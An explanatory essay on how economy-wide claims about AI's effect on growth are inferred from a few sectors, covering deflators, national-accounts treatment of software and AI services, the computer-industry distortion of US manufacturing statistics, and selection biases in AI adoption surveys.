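# Inferring economy-wide effects of AI from a few poorly measured sectors

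## What an economy-wide claim about AI says, and what it is usually based on

Economists, AI developers, investors and journalists often estimate how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect a whole economy from its effects so far on a few activities, especially software development. The simplest version of this inference is that because programmers work much faster with AI, the economy will grow much faster.

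The economics blog Conversable Economist reports both task-level and economy-wide estimates from economists at the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries). In studies of particular tasks, AI tools improved coding by 56% and customer service by 14%. For the United States as a whole, the same economists expect AI to add 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, or roughly 3 to 7% after ten years. Both sets of numbers can be right, because a coding study covers people doing one kind of task, while the national figure covers everything the country produces, including haircuts, hospital care and housing.

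*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), for example, estimates an economy-wide effect from experiments on consulting, data-analysis and management tasks. It extends the trend of improving AI models ten years ahead and applies the resulting gain to about a fifth of all tasks in the economy. Multiplying these figures gives a rise in GDP of about 20% over the decade. Whether such an estimate is credible depends on the steps between the experiments and the total, and first of all on what the total measures.

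### The quantities involved

A firm's value added is what it produces minus what it buys from other producers. A software firm that sells $10 million of software a year and pays $3 million for cloud computing has value added of $7 million. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of value added over all producers in a country. If the cloud company sells only to this firm and buys nothing from other producers, the two companies contribute $10 million to GDP ($7 million plus $3 million), though their sales total $13 million. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) also publishes the sales-based figure, which it calls gross output, so it helps to check which figure a claim about a booming industry uses.

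Nominal output is measured at current prices. Real output measures the quantity produced, which statisticians estimate by adjusting nominal output with a price index called the deflator. If spending on software rises by 6% and the software deflator by 2%, real software output has risen by about 4%. Growth forecasts are nearly always about real GDP, so the deflator matters a great deal, and a good one is hard to build for a product that keeps changing. If the price of software of a given quality had actually fallen by 3%, the same 6% rise in spending would have meant real growth of about 9%. The Congressional Research Service (2019) notes that estimates of real output can be too low or too high, depending on how statisticians construct the index.

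Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. If ten programmers work a total of 400 hours a week and produce $40,000 of value added, their labour productivity is $100 an hour. If they then produce $50,000 in the same hours, at unchanged prices, it has risen by 25%. The increase need not come from AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) lists better skills, better management, economies of scale and more equipment among the other things that raise output per hour.

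Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Suppose output grows by 5% while hours stay the same, the stock of machines and buildings grows by 6%, and a third of income goes to the owners of capital. The extra capital then accounts for 2 points of the growth (a third of 6), and TFP for the other 3. BLS uses the general version of this sum:

labour productivity growth = TFP growth + (capital's share × growth in capital per hour) + (labour's share × growth in labour composition)

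Labour composition here means the mix of skills in the workforce. In the example, labour productivity grew by 5% and TFP by 3%, so two people could correctly report different "productivity growth" for the same economy. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, remarks that some commentators on AI use "productivity" to mean output per worker and others use it to mean TFP. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, a compendium of published estimates, lists a 2024 OECD estimate that is 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year when expressed as TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 when expressed as labour productivity growth.

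### Growth, productivity and jobs

People use the same anecdotes to argue that the economy will grow faster, that work will become more productive, and that jobs will disappear, but each claim needs its own evidence.

Claims about economic growth are about real GDP. GDP growth is roughly the growth in hours worked plus the growth in output per hour, so it can come from more people at work, more capital or higher total factor productivity. A boom in data-centre construction can raise GDP while it lasts, even if no user of AI has become more productive. Judging a growth claim therefore requires both GDP data and an account of where the increase came from.

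Productivity claims require measures of both output and inputs for the same workers or firms. Experiments on tasks provide both on a small scale, which is probably why the argument relies on them so heavily. But they don't establish the effect on GDP, which also depends on total hours worked. If output per hour rises by 10% and hours fall by 9%, GDP hardly changes.

Evidence for an economy-wide claim about jobs has to cover employment, hours and wages, both in the occupations AI affects and in those it doesn't, because a worker who leaves an affected occupation may find work in another.

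Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, show how GDP could grow rapidly while unemployment rises sharply. Their model, published by the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, follows the US economy to 2030 under three sets of assumptions. With modest change, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI, and unemployment is 0.1 percentage points higher. With substantial change, GDP is 8.3% higher. In the extreme scenario, GDP growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers (managers, professionals, sales and office staff) is unemployed. Workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45% in that scenario, so total labour income barely changes, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*. Reporting only GDP growth would make this scenario look like a boom, even though the unemployment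 figure alone would suggest a deep recession.

### How far apart the forecasts are

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15% a year. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas quote him in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) and think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They offer 4 to 5% as a "much more reasonable baseline", but say that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast. Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on them and gets at most 0.66% of extra total factor productivity over ten years, or roughly 0.07 points a year.

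Acemoglu's figure is the growth that AI adds, while the figures from Amodei and from Moll and Imas are for total growth. They can be compared using a baseline from Rinehart (2026), *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think*. US growth averaged 2.2% a year from 2000 to 2025, about the pace of Britain in the strongest years of its Industrial Revolution. Against that baseline, Amodei's range implies that AI adds about 8 to 13 percentage points a year, and Moll and Imas's implies 2 to 3. Acemoglu also estimates that AI will raise GDP by 0.93 to 1.16% over the decade once firms have invested in response, which is about a tenth of a point a year and would bring total growth to about 2.3%. Moll and Imas come across as sceptics in their own post, but their estimate of AI's contribution is roughly fifteen to thirty times Acemoglu's.

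Survey forecasts fall between these positions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The median forecast for annual US GDP growth was 2.5%, compared with official and private baselines of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Under the assumption that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the experts' figure rose to around 4%. The high end of the task-based estimates comes from the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used Acemoglu's formula with different inputs and got ten times his result, according to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

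| Who | Figure, per year | Of what | Total or addition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, in Moll and Imas | 10–15% | GDP growth | Total |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 15% by 2030 | GDP growth | Total |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | GDP growth | Total |
| Karger and colleagues, rapid AI progress | about 4% | GDP growth | Total |
| Karger and colleagues, median answer | 2.5% | GDP growth | Total |
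| Aghion and Bunel, in MIT Stone Center | 0.68 points | TFP growth | Addition |
| Acemoglu | about 0.07 points | TFP growth | Addition |

Even careful writers confuse total growth with the growth that AI adds. Cunningham's compendium lists "excess" growth ranging from +0.07% to +30%, but the 30% comes from a model by the research group Epoch AI, and Cunningham's own summary describes it as total growth in world output. (Ege Erdil, the lead author, says he does not personally predict such growth for the US over the next ten years.) AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) likewise gives the range as 0.1 to 30% *added* to annual growth. The confusion matters little at the top of the range, where the difference is 2 points in 30, but it would be a serious error at the bottom, because an economy with total growth of 0.07% is stagnating.

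Moll and Imas sensibly recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. An economy that grows by 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, and one that grows by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large. If growth starts in Amodei's range and stays there, the country will be four to eight times as rich after 15 years, compared with about 40% richer at the 2.2% baseline.

### Extrapolating from the next desk

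Some people expect much larger economic effects from AI than others do. Moll and Imas's main explanation is that these people may extrapolate from their immediate environment to the rest of the economy. Moll and Imas also mention motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant growth models. They do not attribute the disagreement to differing views of the technology. They call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities is already under way.

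This is plausible, and it fits the pattern described in Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), where economists almost uniformly expect AI to add less than 3% a year to growth and technologists expect far more. It is still a guess about psychology, and some evidence contradicts a simple version of it. The median AI company employee in Karger and colleagues' survey also expected growth of about 2.5%, although few people have seen AI change the work around them more. Perhaps the predictions that circulate come from an unrepresentative minority of the industry, or views have changed since the survey, which predates spring 2026. Asterisk's essay offers a different explanation, that each side starts from beliefs formed by a lifetime of other evidence. When the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people with opposed views to spend 20 to 80 hours on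 one another's arguments, their forecasts did not converge.

Where a belief came from does not settle whether it is true. A programmer who generalises from a transformed office might be right about the economy, but early, and an economist whose university department has changed little can make the same kind of generalisation. The inference itself can be checked. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run outcome mainly because they differ on what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because of differences over how fast AI will improve. Most of the dispute is therefore about the steps from capable AI to a national total.

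Take a company whose programmers now finish 50% more tasks a week. To get from there to a forecast for GDP, one has to establish five things:

1. Measurement. Finished tasks are not value added, and the real output of software depends on a deflator that may be wrong.
2. Coverage. The company, its programmers and the tasks it counts may differ from all those that nobody reported on.
3. Weight. If software made up 4% of GDP, a 50% rise in its real output would raise GDP by about 2%, once. Spread over ten years, that is 0.2 points a year. It goes on adding to growth only if the gain itself goes on growing.
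4. The response of the rest of the economy. Cheaper software helps the industries that buy it, but work that AI does not improve can hold back the result. Fast automation across the whole economy is only one of five assumptions that Moll and Imas think double-digit growth requires.
5. Agreement with national data. A large effect that has already happened should have left traces in GDP, productivity or employment, unless there is a specific reason why it has not.

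Errors at any of these steps can make an economy-wide estimate too high or too low. Enthusiastic early users may make a sector's gain look more general than it is. Acemoglu's estimate, by contrast, may be too low, because its cost savings come from experiments published in 2023 on AI models that are now several generations old, and it deliberately leaves out any effect of AI on scientific discovery. According to the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026), GDP data can also overstate AI's immediate contribution, because they count the enormous spending on equipment, while understating its wider effects on productivity. The newsletter Import AI reports on a paper by economists who find the "AI economy" in the United States growing at about 2,000% a year and have to explain why so little of this growth is visible in GDP.

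National figures that show little change are therefore less conclusive than they seem. Korinek and colleagues observe that the muted labour-market effects so far are consistent with both a modest scenario and the very beginning of an extreme one. In their model, almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027.

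## Checking how the sector's output is measured

Most claims about the output of software or AI companies start from revenue. When a product improves every few months, the choice of deflator can affect estimated real output more than the revenue does.

### How much depends on the deflator

The calculation is a division:

real growth = (1 + revenue growth) ÷ (1 + price change) − 1

Take a sector that makes up 2% of the economy and whose revenue rises by 10% in a year.

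| Change in prices | Real growth of the sector | Contribution to GDP growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +3% | 6.8% | 0.14 points |
| −5% | 15.8% | 0.32 points |
| −30% | 57% | 1.14 points |

The customers, invoices and software are the same in every row, but the sector barely affects the year's GDP growth in the first row, while in the last row it contributes about half of the 2.2% a year that the US economy has averaged since 2000.

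Official price indexes for computers have fallen as fast as 30% a year because they adjust for quality. The simplest method, the matched model, compares the price of an identical product at two dates, so it misses most of the improvement that arrives with a new product. Hedonic methods instead estimate what buyers pay for each characteristic, such as speed or memory. Suppose this year's laptop costs $1,000, the same as last year's, but has extra speed and memory that would have cost $300 a year ago. Then $1,000 now buys what used to cost $1,300, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 23%.

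*Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint* (Zvi Griliches, 1998), first given as an address in 1994, describes what happened when US statisticians adopted this method. Until 1986 the national accounts treated computer prices as unchanged. That year the BEA introduced a hedonic index that fell by about 15% a year or more, and revised its figures back to 1972. When prices fall by 15% a year, flat spending on computers counts as real growth of nearly 18% a year. About a third of the apparent recovery of manufacturing productivity in the 1980s came from the new index.

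Griliches thought the index was a major advance but objected that the BEA had applied it to only one product. Computer makers buy a lot of semiconductors, whose prices had no similar adjustment, so the statistics understated the quantity of chips going into each machine and seriously overstated the industry's productivity growth. The same error is possible for AI companies, which buy enormous amounts of computing. The table above avoids it only by treating revenue as if it were value added.

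### Computers in US manufacturing

The best-documented case of one small industry distorting a larger total is American manufacturing around the turn of the century. Factories lost more than five million jobs after 2000, over 30% of their workforce. Yet the sector's real value added grew by 3.6% a year from 1997 to 2007, faster than the whole economy's 2.9%. Many commentators concluded that manufacturing was healthy and that automation had taken the jobs. In the Upjohn Institute's *Is American Manufacturing in Decline?*, Susan Houseman quotes a *New York Times* article that based this argument on record output in 2016, and says such analysts have misread the numbers.

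Houseman, Bartik and Sturgeon (2015), in *Measuring Manufacturing*, found that excluding computers and electronic products lowered manufacturing's growth rate from 3.6% a year to 1.2%. That industry accounted for only 10 to 13% of manufacturing value added, but its real value added grew by 22% a year, while the next-fastest-growing industry, petroleum and coal products, grew by less than 5%. These figures are roughly consistent, since 12% of the sector growing at 22% contributes about 2.6 points and the other 88% growing at 1.2% contributes about 1.1. Over the longer period from 2000 to 2011, real value added in the rest of manufacturing fell by about 5%.

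Nearly all of the industry's growth came from the price indexes. Between 1997 and 2011 the official index fell by 52% a year for microprocessors, 36% for portable computers and 28% for desktops. IndustryWeek's *No, American Manufacturing Isn't Really Booming* reports that since 1997, value added in computers and electronics had risen by 45% in current dollars and by 699% after adjustment for prices. Those two numbers imply that the price index had fallen by about 82%.

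None of this makes the 699% figure false. A computer buyer in 2011 did get far more for the money than one in 1997. But people used the total to draw three conclusions that it could not support.

The first mistaken conclusion was that American factories in general were thriving, which the 1.2% figure contradicts. The error was even larger for some states. Oregon had the fastest manufacturing growth in the country, at 15.1% a year, but excluding computers its growth was 1.1% and it ranked 25th. New Mexico dropped from 11th to 49th.

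People also took the growth as a sign that the United States was a competitive place to make computers, when production was leaving. The country's share of the world's personal computer assembly fell from 12% in 2001 to about 5% in 2012, and its share of semiconductor capacity fell from 19% in 2000 to 13% in 2013.

The third conclusion was that automation had replaced workers. But if a worker assembles the same number of computers as before and each is twice as good, measured labour productivity doubles even though the factory needs just as many workers. Houseman and colleagues attribute most of the industry's productivity growth to better product design of this kind, in plants that had been highly automated for decades. They cite a McKinsey report that attributes the industry's large net job losses to production moving abroad. Inferring from a jump in software productivity how many programmers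 are no longer needed risks the same mistake.

The distortion also affected research. When demand for a state's manufactured goods rises by 1%, factory employment there should rise by about 1%. Houseman and colleagues estimated a rise of 0.06% when they included all of manufacturing, which would mean that extra orders created almost no jobs. When they excluded computers, the estimate was 1.07%, though it was very imprecise. After they left out Alaska, Hawaii and the District of Columbia, the estimates were 0.08% with computers and a statistically significant 0.69% without them.

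Nobody seems to know how accurate the computer price indexes were. Houseman and colleagues suspect that the indexes overstate the benefit to users, partly because people often have to upgrade just to stay compatible with others. In an interview with the Minneapolis Fed, Houseman would not guess at the size or even the direction of the error. She warned that when statisticians adjust one industry's prices so aggressively, a mistake can swing the figures for manufacturing and even for GDP. Her remedy, which would take little work, is to publish the total with and without the dominant industry.

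Software may now be in a similar position. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, studied the US nonfarm business sector, where labour productivity growth rose from 0.8% a year in 2012–2017 to 2.0% in 2017–2024. They attribute half of that acceleration, and more than 40% of the acceleration in TFP, to software, which is about 6% of the sector. Their figure includes what other industries gained by using more software, so the growth is less concentrated than it was with computers. They interpret software's contribution as an early sign of AI, but part of it probably has other causes, since generative AI only came into wide use in late 2022.

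### Sectors whose output is hard to measure

Leaving out the fast-growing industry is a good test, but it can mislead. Griliches compared productivity growth with research spending across 143 manufacturing industries. The estimated return on research and development for 1973–1989 was 36% with computers included and 13% without them. Griliches suspected that the estimate fell because computers were the one high-technology industry with a decent price index, not because research had stopped raising productivity in other industries.

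He tested this for 1978–1989 by correcting three industries. He lowered the productivity growth of computers to allow for their better chips, gave semiconductors a price index like the one for computers, and adjusted pharmaceuticals for the arrival of generic drugs. Generics cost about half as much as the original brand, but statisticians treated them as separate products, so when patients switched, the industry's measured output fell instead of its price index. After these corrections, the estimated return excluding computers rose from about 12% to 35%, which showed that computers had been an outlier partly because the other industries were poorly measured.

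Griliches then extended the point to the whole economy. He called agriculture, mining, manufacturing, transport, communications and utilities "reasonably measurable". He called construction, trade, finance, other services and government unmeasurable, meaning that their productivity figures could not be trusted. His scale ran from wheat, the easiest to measure, to lawyers' services, the hardest. The measurable part fell from 48.7% of the US economy in 1947 to 30.9% in 1990.

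The sectors in the second group lack a countable unit of output. A car plant makes cars, but as Sytsma (2025) points out in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, the product of a hospital, law firm, university or software company is much harder to define. Government services also have no market price, so statisticians often value them at the cost of the inputs used to provide them.

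Suppose a benefits office spends $10 million on staff to process 100,000 claims, and with AI it processes the same claims equally well for $8 million. If statisticians value its output at cost and wages have not changed, its measured output falls by 20% and its measured productivity stays the same. If the office instead keeps all its staff and uses AI to halve its wrong decisions, neither measure changes. Some countries reduce this problem by counting pupils taught or patients treated. But Coyle and Poquiz (2025) note in *Making AI Count* that these counts have mostly covered services delivered, while much of the benefit of AI may lie in how well those services work. In health care, where output figures often rest on costs or revenue, an earlier diagnosis that avoids an operation can lower measured output.

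Private business services have prices, but rarely for a fixed product. If a law firm charges by the hour and AI halves the hours needed to draft a contract, the firm's revenue from that contract halves. An index of hourly fees will not fall, so measured real output also halves, even though the client gets the same contract.

Griliches used this to explain why computers were slow to appear in the productivity figures. Over three-quarters of investment in them had gone into sectors whose gains nobody could have measured. AI use is also concentrated in hard-to-measure sectors, though less clearly. In two British surveys from 2023 and 2024 that Coyle and Poquiz compare, 27 to 29% of firms in finance, property and business services were using or testing AI, against 14 to 16% in farming, mining, manufacturing and utilities as a group. The highest rate, 34%, was in transport, storage and communication,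 which Griliches would have called measurable.

Weak measured growth in health care or legal services is poor evidence that AI has had no effect there, and no evidence that it has produced large unmeasured gains. Claims about gains in these sectors need direct evidence, such as error rates, waiting times or the cost of a completed case.

### AI in the national accounts

AI adds some problems of its own. The first is that most users do not pay for it. Coyle and Poquiz cite about 15.5 million subscribers to ChatGPT's standard paid service in May 2025, out of an estimated 400 million weekly users, so roughly 96% paid nothing (they say 97%). When somebody uses the free version to plan a holiday, GDP includes no household consumption for that use. If free use at work helps a firm produce and sell more, the extra sales do enter GDP, but the gain is recorded under the firm's own industry, with no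 link to AI.

When firms do pay, they mostly pay for access to a model running in someone else's data centre. Statisticians have to record this spending either as a current purchase, like electricity, or as investment, like a machine. The earlier example, in which a software firm and its cloud supplier together contributed $10 million to GDP, treated the firm's $3 million cloud bill as a current purchase. But if the firm used the cloud services to build something it will keep for years, such as a customised model, the $3 million counts as investment. The firm's value added is then $10 million, and the two companies' combined contribution to GDP is $13 million.

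In the preliminary draft *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) distinguish that case from a more common one, in which a firm uses AI services for current work, such as answering this month's customer queries. They treat the firm's payments as rent for the provider's equipment and models. In their analysis, they move the corresponding capital income from the provider to the user, which leaves GDP unchanged to a first approximation. Recording these payments as ordinary purchases makes AI look more concentrated in the companies that produce it than it is.

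New international rules settle only part of this. The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the standard countries follow to compile GDP, treats a software licence of a year or more as the buyer's asset, even if the software runs in the cloud. It does not treat pay-per-use access to a model, the usual way for firms to buy AI, as an asset, nor most spending on retraining staff and reorganising work around AI. Leaving out this retraining and reorganisation can make measured productivity dip before it rises (the "J-curve").

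Software that firms write for themselves counts as investment, but statisticians value it at cost because nobody buys it. A bank that uses AI to build a payments system for half of what it would have spent therefore records half the investment. A price index that fell by half would correct this, but an index based on programmers' wages would not fall. The BEA builds its software deflator partly from input costs, and according to Bontadini and colleagues, the deflator understates quality improvement even for traditional software. This matters a great deal for AI because AI is best at writing code, and much of that code is never sold.

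For AI models themselves, the same draft finds no official price index that adjusts for what the models can do, so it builds a trial one from the launch prices of 21 leading models released between March 2023 and March 2026. Companies charge by the token, which is about three-quarters of a word, and the price of a million tokens fell from $45 to $21 over the period. The fitted trend is a fall of 24.5% a year. Dividing each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, gives a fall of 38.5% a year. For the sector in the table above, with revenue up by 10%, the unadjusted index would give real growth of 46% and the adjusted index 79%.

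I would not build a forecast on either number.

The 95% confidence interval for the first estimate runs from a fall of 46% a year to a rise of 6%, and for the second from a fall of 56% to a fall of 14%. The size of the quality adjustment is also hard to reconcile with the draft's own figures. At the rates of improvement it gives, the capability score rose by about a third over the three years. Dividing by that increase would turn $21 into about $16, but the draft gives an adjusted price of about $8. A test score also isn't a quantity of output. GPT-5 scores 150 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 130, but customers don't necessarily value GPT-5 15% more. It is worth far more to them for a task that only it can do, and may be worth no more for a simple summary.

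Other choices may make the fall look too small. The authors leave out DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that scored about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and cost $1.37 per million tokens, because they consider its price a deliberate attempt to break into the market. But customers who switched to it still saved money, as patients did when they switched to generic drugs.

The lack of a price index for AI services has probably not caused official statistics to miss a large national boom so far. By the draft's estimates, AI services made up about 6% of the world software market in 2025. If the official deflator missed a 38.5% annual price fall in AI services, it would miss about 63% real growth in them and understate growth in software as a whole by about 3.8 percentage points a year. Since software is 4% of GDP, GDP growth would be understated by about 0.15 percentage points. This figure is too high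 to the extent that businesses buy AI as an input, because a better index would then raise the provider's real output and the customer's real purchases by the same amount, leaving GDP unchanged and shifting measured productivity from the customer to the provider. The error will grow with AI's share of the software market, which the draft projects will be 79% by 2035.

### Why code volume is not output

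Because prices are so uncertain, one alternative is to count what people produce. Anthropic's engineers, for example, each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the company's securities filing. Claude, Anthropic's own model, wrote more than 90% of the code contributed in September.

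This is good evidence that the work has changed. But code is an input to a product, and its quantity has no fixed relation to the product's value. Translating a program into another programming language can add hundreds of thousands of lines without giving users any new function, and an engineer may improve a program by deleting half of it. When code takes little effort to write, people also sensibly use it for things that didn't justify an engineer's time before, such as a one-off chart or a fifth version of an experiment, so the average line is worth less than it was in 2024, perhaps much less.

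Code per engineer also leaves out most of the inputs. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. If that company-wide ratio held for engineers, code per hour of human and agent work combined would have risen roughly sixfold. This figure is only illustrative because an agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's, but the computing behind the agents' hours costs money that a per-engineer figure omits.

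Wilmers and colleagues also find that human attention now limits what the agents can achieve. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff respond by building software to keep track of the agents, so some of the additional code may be overhead. Measures closer to output, including sales per salesperson and contracts processed, rose too. The study also follows the same employees over time and finds that their output increased as they adopted new AI tools, so a change in who works there can't explain the increase. However, growing demand for Claude could raise sales per person even if the sales staff worked as before.

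National accountants would value most of this code at cost, because it is for Anthropic's own use. A 45-fold rise in the volume of code would then raise measured output only as far as the company spent more on engineers and computing, and measured output per dollar spent might hardly increase. The value of the code depends on how much better or cheaper it makes the products that customers buy, which brings back the problem of pricing a model that keeps improving.

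### Questions to ask about a sector figure

- Is it revenue, value added or a count of activity? For a count of code, tokens or closed support tickets, ask what customers received as a result and what they paid for it.
- What would growth have been with flat prices? If most of it disappears, the claim is really about product quality, and the evidence for it has to be evidence about quality.
- Did whoever adjusted the sector's prices also adjust the prices of what it buys, especially chips and computing?
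- How fast did the total grow without this sector? If the answer is "slowly", check whether the remaining sectors are ones whose output anybody can measure.
- Where did free use, cloud services and internally written software go? A change in how firms obtain software can look like a change in how much they produce.
- If AI had doubled what these workers achieve, would this statistic have moved? For a public service valued at cost the answer is no, and for a count of lines of code it could have moved 45-fold without any such doubling.

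## Checking which workers, firms and tasks the evidence covers

Even a well-measured gain applies only to the people and tasks studied. Extending it to a whole sector or economy requires knowing how those people and tasks came to be in the data. Researchers choose which occupations to study, workers choose whether to use AI, some workers agree to join an experiment and pick tasks for it, and someone decides whether to publish the result. Each choice can produce a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the observed cases differ systematically from the rest.

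### The occupations and tasks that researchers choose

Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* reviews research up to March 2026. By my count, 18 of the studies measure AI's effect on a particular kind of work. Seven of those are about software developers, although computing and mathematical occupations account for 7.6% of US employment. Most of the other 11 cover office work such as writing, consulting, advertising and customer service, and none covers building, cleaning, driving or nursing.

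Researchers have good reasons to start with software, since AI is good at it and developers' tools record every change. For the same reasons, an average over software studies probably overstates the gain in a typical job, though some less-studied jobs may gain as much or more. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, radiologists supported by AI did 44% fewer mammogram readings and found 29% more cancers.

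Measured gains also depend on the task. In one experiment that Imas describes, consultants with access to GPT-4 worked 25% faster on tasks within the model's abilities, but did 19 percentage points worse than consultants without AI on a task beyond the model's abilities. The 56% gain in coding that the OECD economists cite appears to come from an experiment in which programmers wrote a very basic web server. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that this task is unlike most software work and that AI models' training data probably included many similar programs.

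### How many workers and firms use AI

Published figures for AI use in the United States differ by a factor of four. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses the Census Bureau's survey of businesses. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of workers, and *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of nearly 750 corporate executives, mostly finance chiefs. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares several surveys, including an Atlanta Fed survey of business leaders.

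| Source | What the figure counts | Period | Figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bonney and colleagues | Firms using AI in any business function | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 18% |
| Bonney and colleagues | The same, weighted by employment | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% |
| Bick and colleagues | Workers using generative AI for their job | May 2026 | 45% |
| Baslandze and colleagues | Firms in the sample that invested in AI | 2025 | 58.5% |
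| Atlanta Fed survey, in Allen | Firms using AI, weighted by employment | Nov 2025 | 78% |

Estimates of AI use vary partly because surveys count different things. An economy might have 99 firms with 10 workers each and one firm with 1,010. If only the large firm uses AI, and 200 of its workers use it, then 1% of firms use AI, about 50% of workers have an employer that uses it, and 10% of workers use it themselves. US employment is also concentrated in large firms. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ 56% of workers.

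The Census figures cast some doubt on Allen's view that differences in samples and units of analysis are probably the main reason the surveys disagree. Weighting by employment raises the Census rate only to 32%, which is 46 points below the Atlanta Fed's figure. The weighted rate should also exceed the share of workers who use AI, because it counts all of a firm's employees even if only one of them uses AI. Yet it is lower than the 41% of workers who reported using generative AI in November 2025.

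Either many firms miss AI use by their staff, or the worker survey overstates it. Some evidence supports the first explanation, since Bonney and colleagues found workers using AI in firms that had not formally adopted it. When the Census Bureau asked firms about use by workers, firms with 41% of employment reported some. But that would match the worker survey only if nearly everyone in those firms used AI, so the difference between the surveys is still not fully explained.

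The wording of survey questions also affects measured AI use. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then broadened the question to any business function, and reported use in manufacturing jumped by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, which implies a rise from about 5% to 12%. Joining the old and new series therefore produces a boom that mostly reflects the new wording. Growth within the new series has been slow. The rate was between 17% and 20% from December to early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and just over 21% in the second quarter, according to a BEA paper cited by TechInformed.

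Each survey also has its own sources of bias. Executives may feel pressure to report that their firm uses AI, and the median firm in Baslandze and colleagues' sample has 118 employees, far more than a typical US firm. Both probably push the figure up. Only about 10% of businesses answered the Census survey, and nobody knows how the rest differ. Bick and colleagues recruit from a paid online panel, whose members may be unusually comfortable with technology, though their figures for ChatGPT use agree with a survey that sampled people by home address. They also miss people who use AI without realising it, for example through automatic writing suggestions, which would push their figures down.

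These rates don't measure how much work people do with AI. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% used it daily. Among firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions. Multiplying an adoption rate by the gain from an experiment in which people used AI throughout would therefore overstate the total gain.

AI companies have much more detailed data, because they can classify millions of conversations by the kind of work involved. But their logs don't cover people who don't use the product, so they can't show what share of workers use AI for a task. The companies also don't usually know a user's occupation. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's data fall under "Edit written materials or documents", a task listed for occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers. A lawyer editing a contract and a scientist editing a paper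 may both be counted there. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with logs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. The ten most common tasks made up 46 to 61% of use in the logs, compared with 22% in the survey, so the logs probably make AI use look more concentrated than it is.

### Whether the people who use AI are typical

Suppose 20% of workers use AI and become 30% more productive, while the other 80% would gain only 5% from it. Extrapolating from the adopters gives a gain of 30%. If everyone used AI, the true gain would be:

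0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

As long as the other 80% don't use it, the gain is only 6%.

The example assumes that people who gain more from AI are the ones who adopt it. That is partly true, since computer scientists and programmers use AI far more than cleaners and nurses do. But it explains less about why, among people with the same duties, some use AI for nearly everything they do and others hardly use it. In Bick and colleagues' data, the task accounts for only 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this to 13%, and adding the worker's identity raises it to 44%.

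In Bick and colleagues' model, a worker uses AI for a task if the gain outweighs the barriers to adopting it, which include learning how to use it and getting around workplace restrictions. The potential gain is the same for everyone who does the task, and only the barriers differ. If so, today's non-users could eventually gain as much as today's users. Extrapolating from users would then give the right estimate of AI's potential effect but not of its present effect.

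Some evidence supports the learning part of this. Current users who already used AI six months earlier apply it to 0.4 more tasks than other current users, and workers perform 4.7 tasks on average. Enthusiasts would also start early and use AI for more tasks, so Bick and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by using differences in workers' duties. Workers are more likely to use AI for a given task when AI use is common for their other tasks. The estimates imply that raising use on the other tasks by 10 percentage points raises it on the given task by 5 to 7 points. This is evidence about how use spreads, and the size of the gains could still differ.

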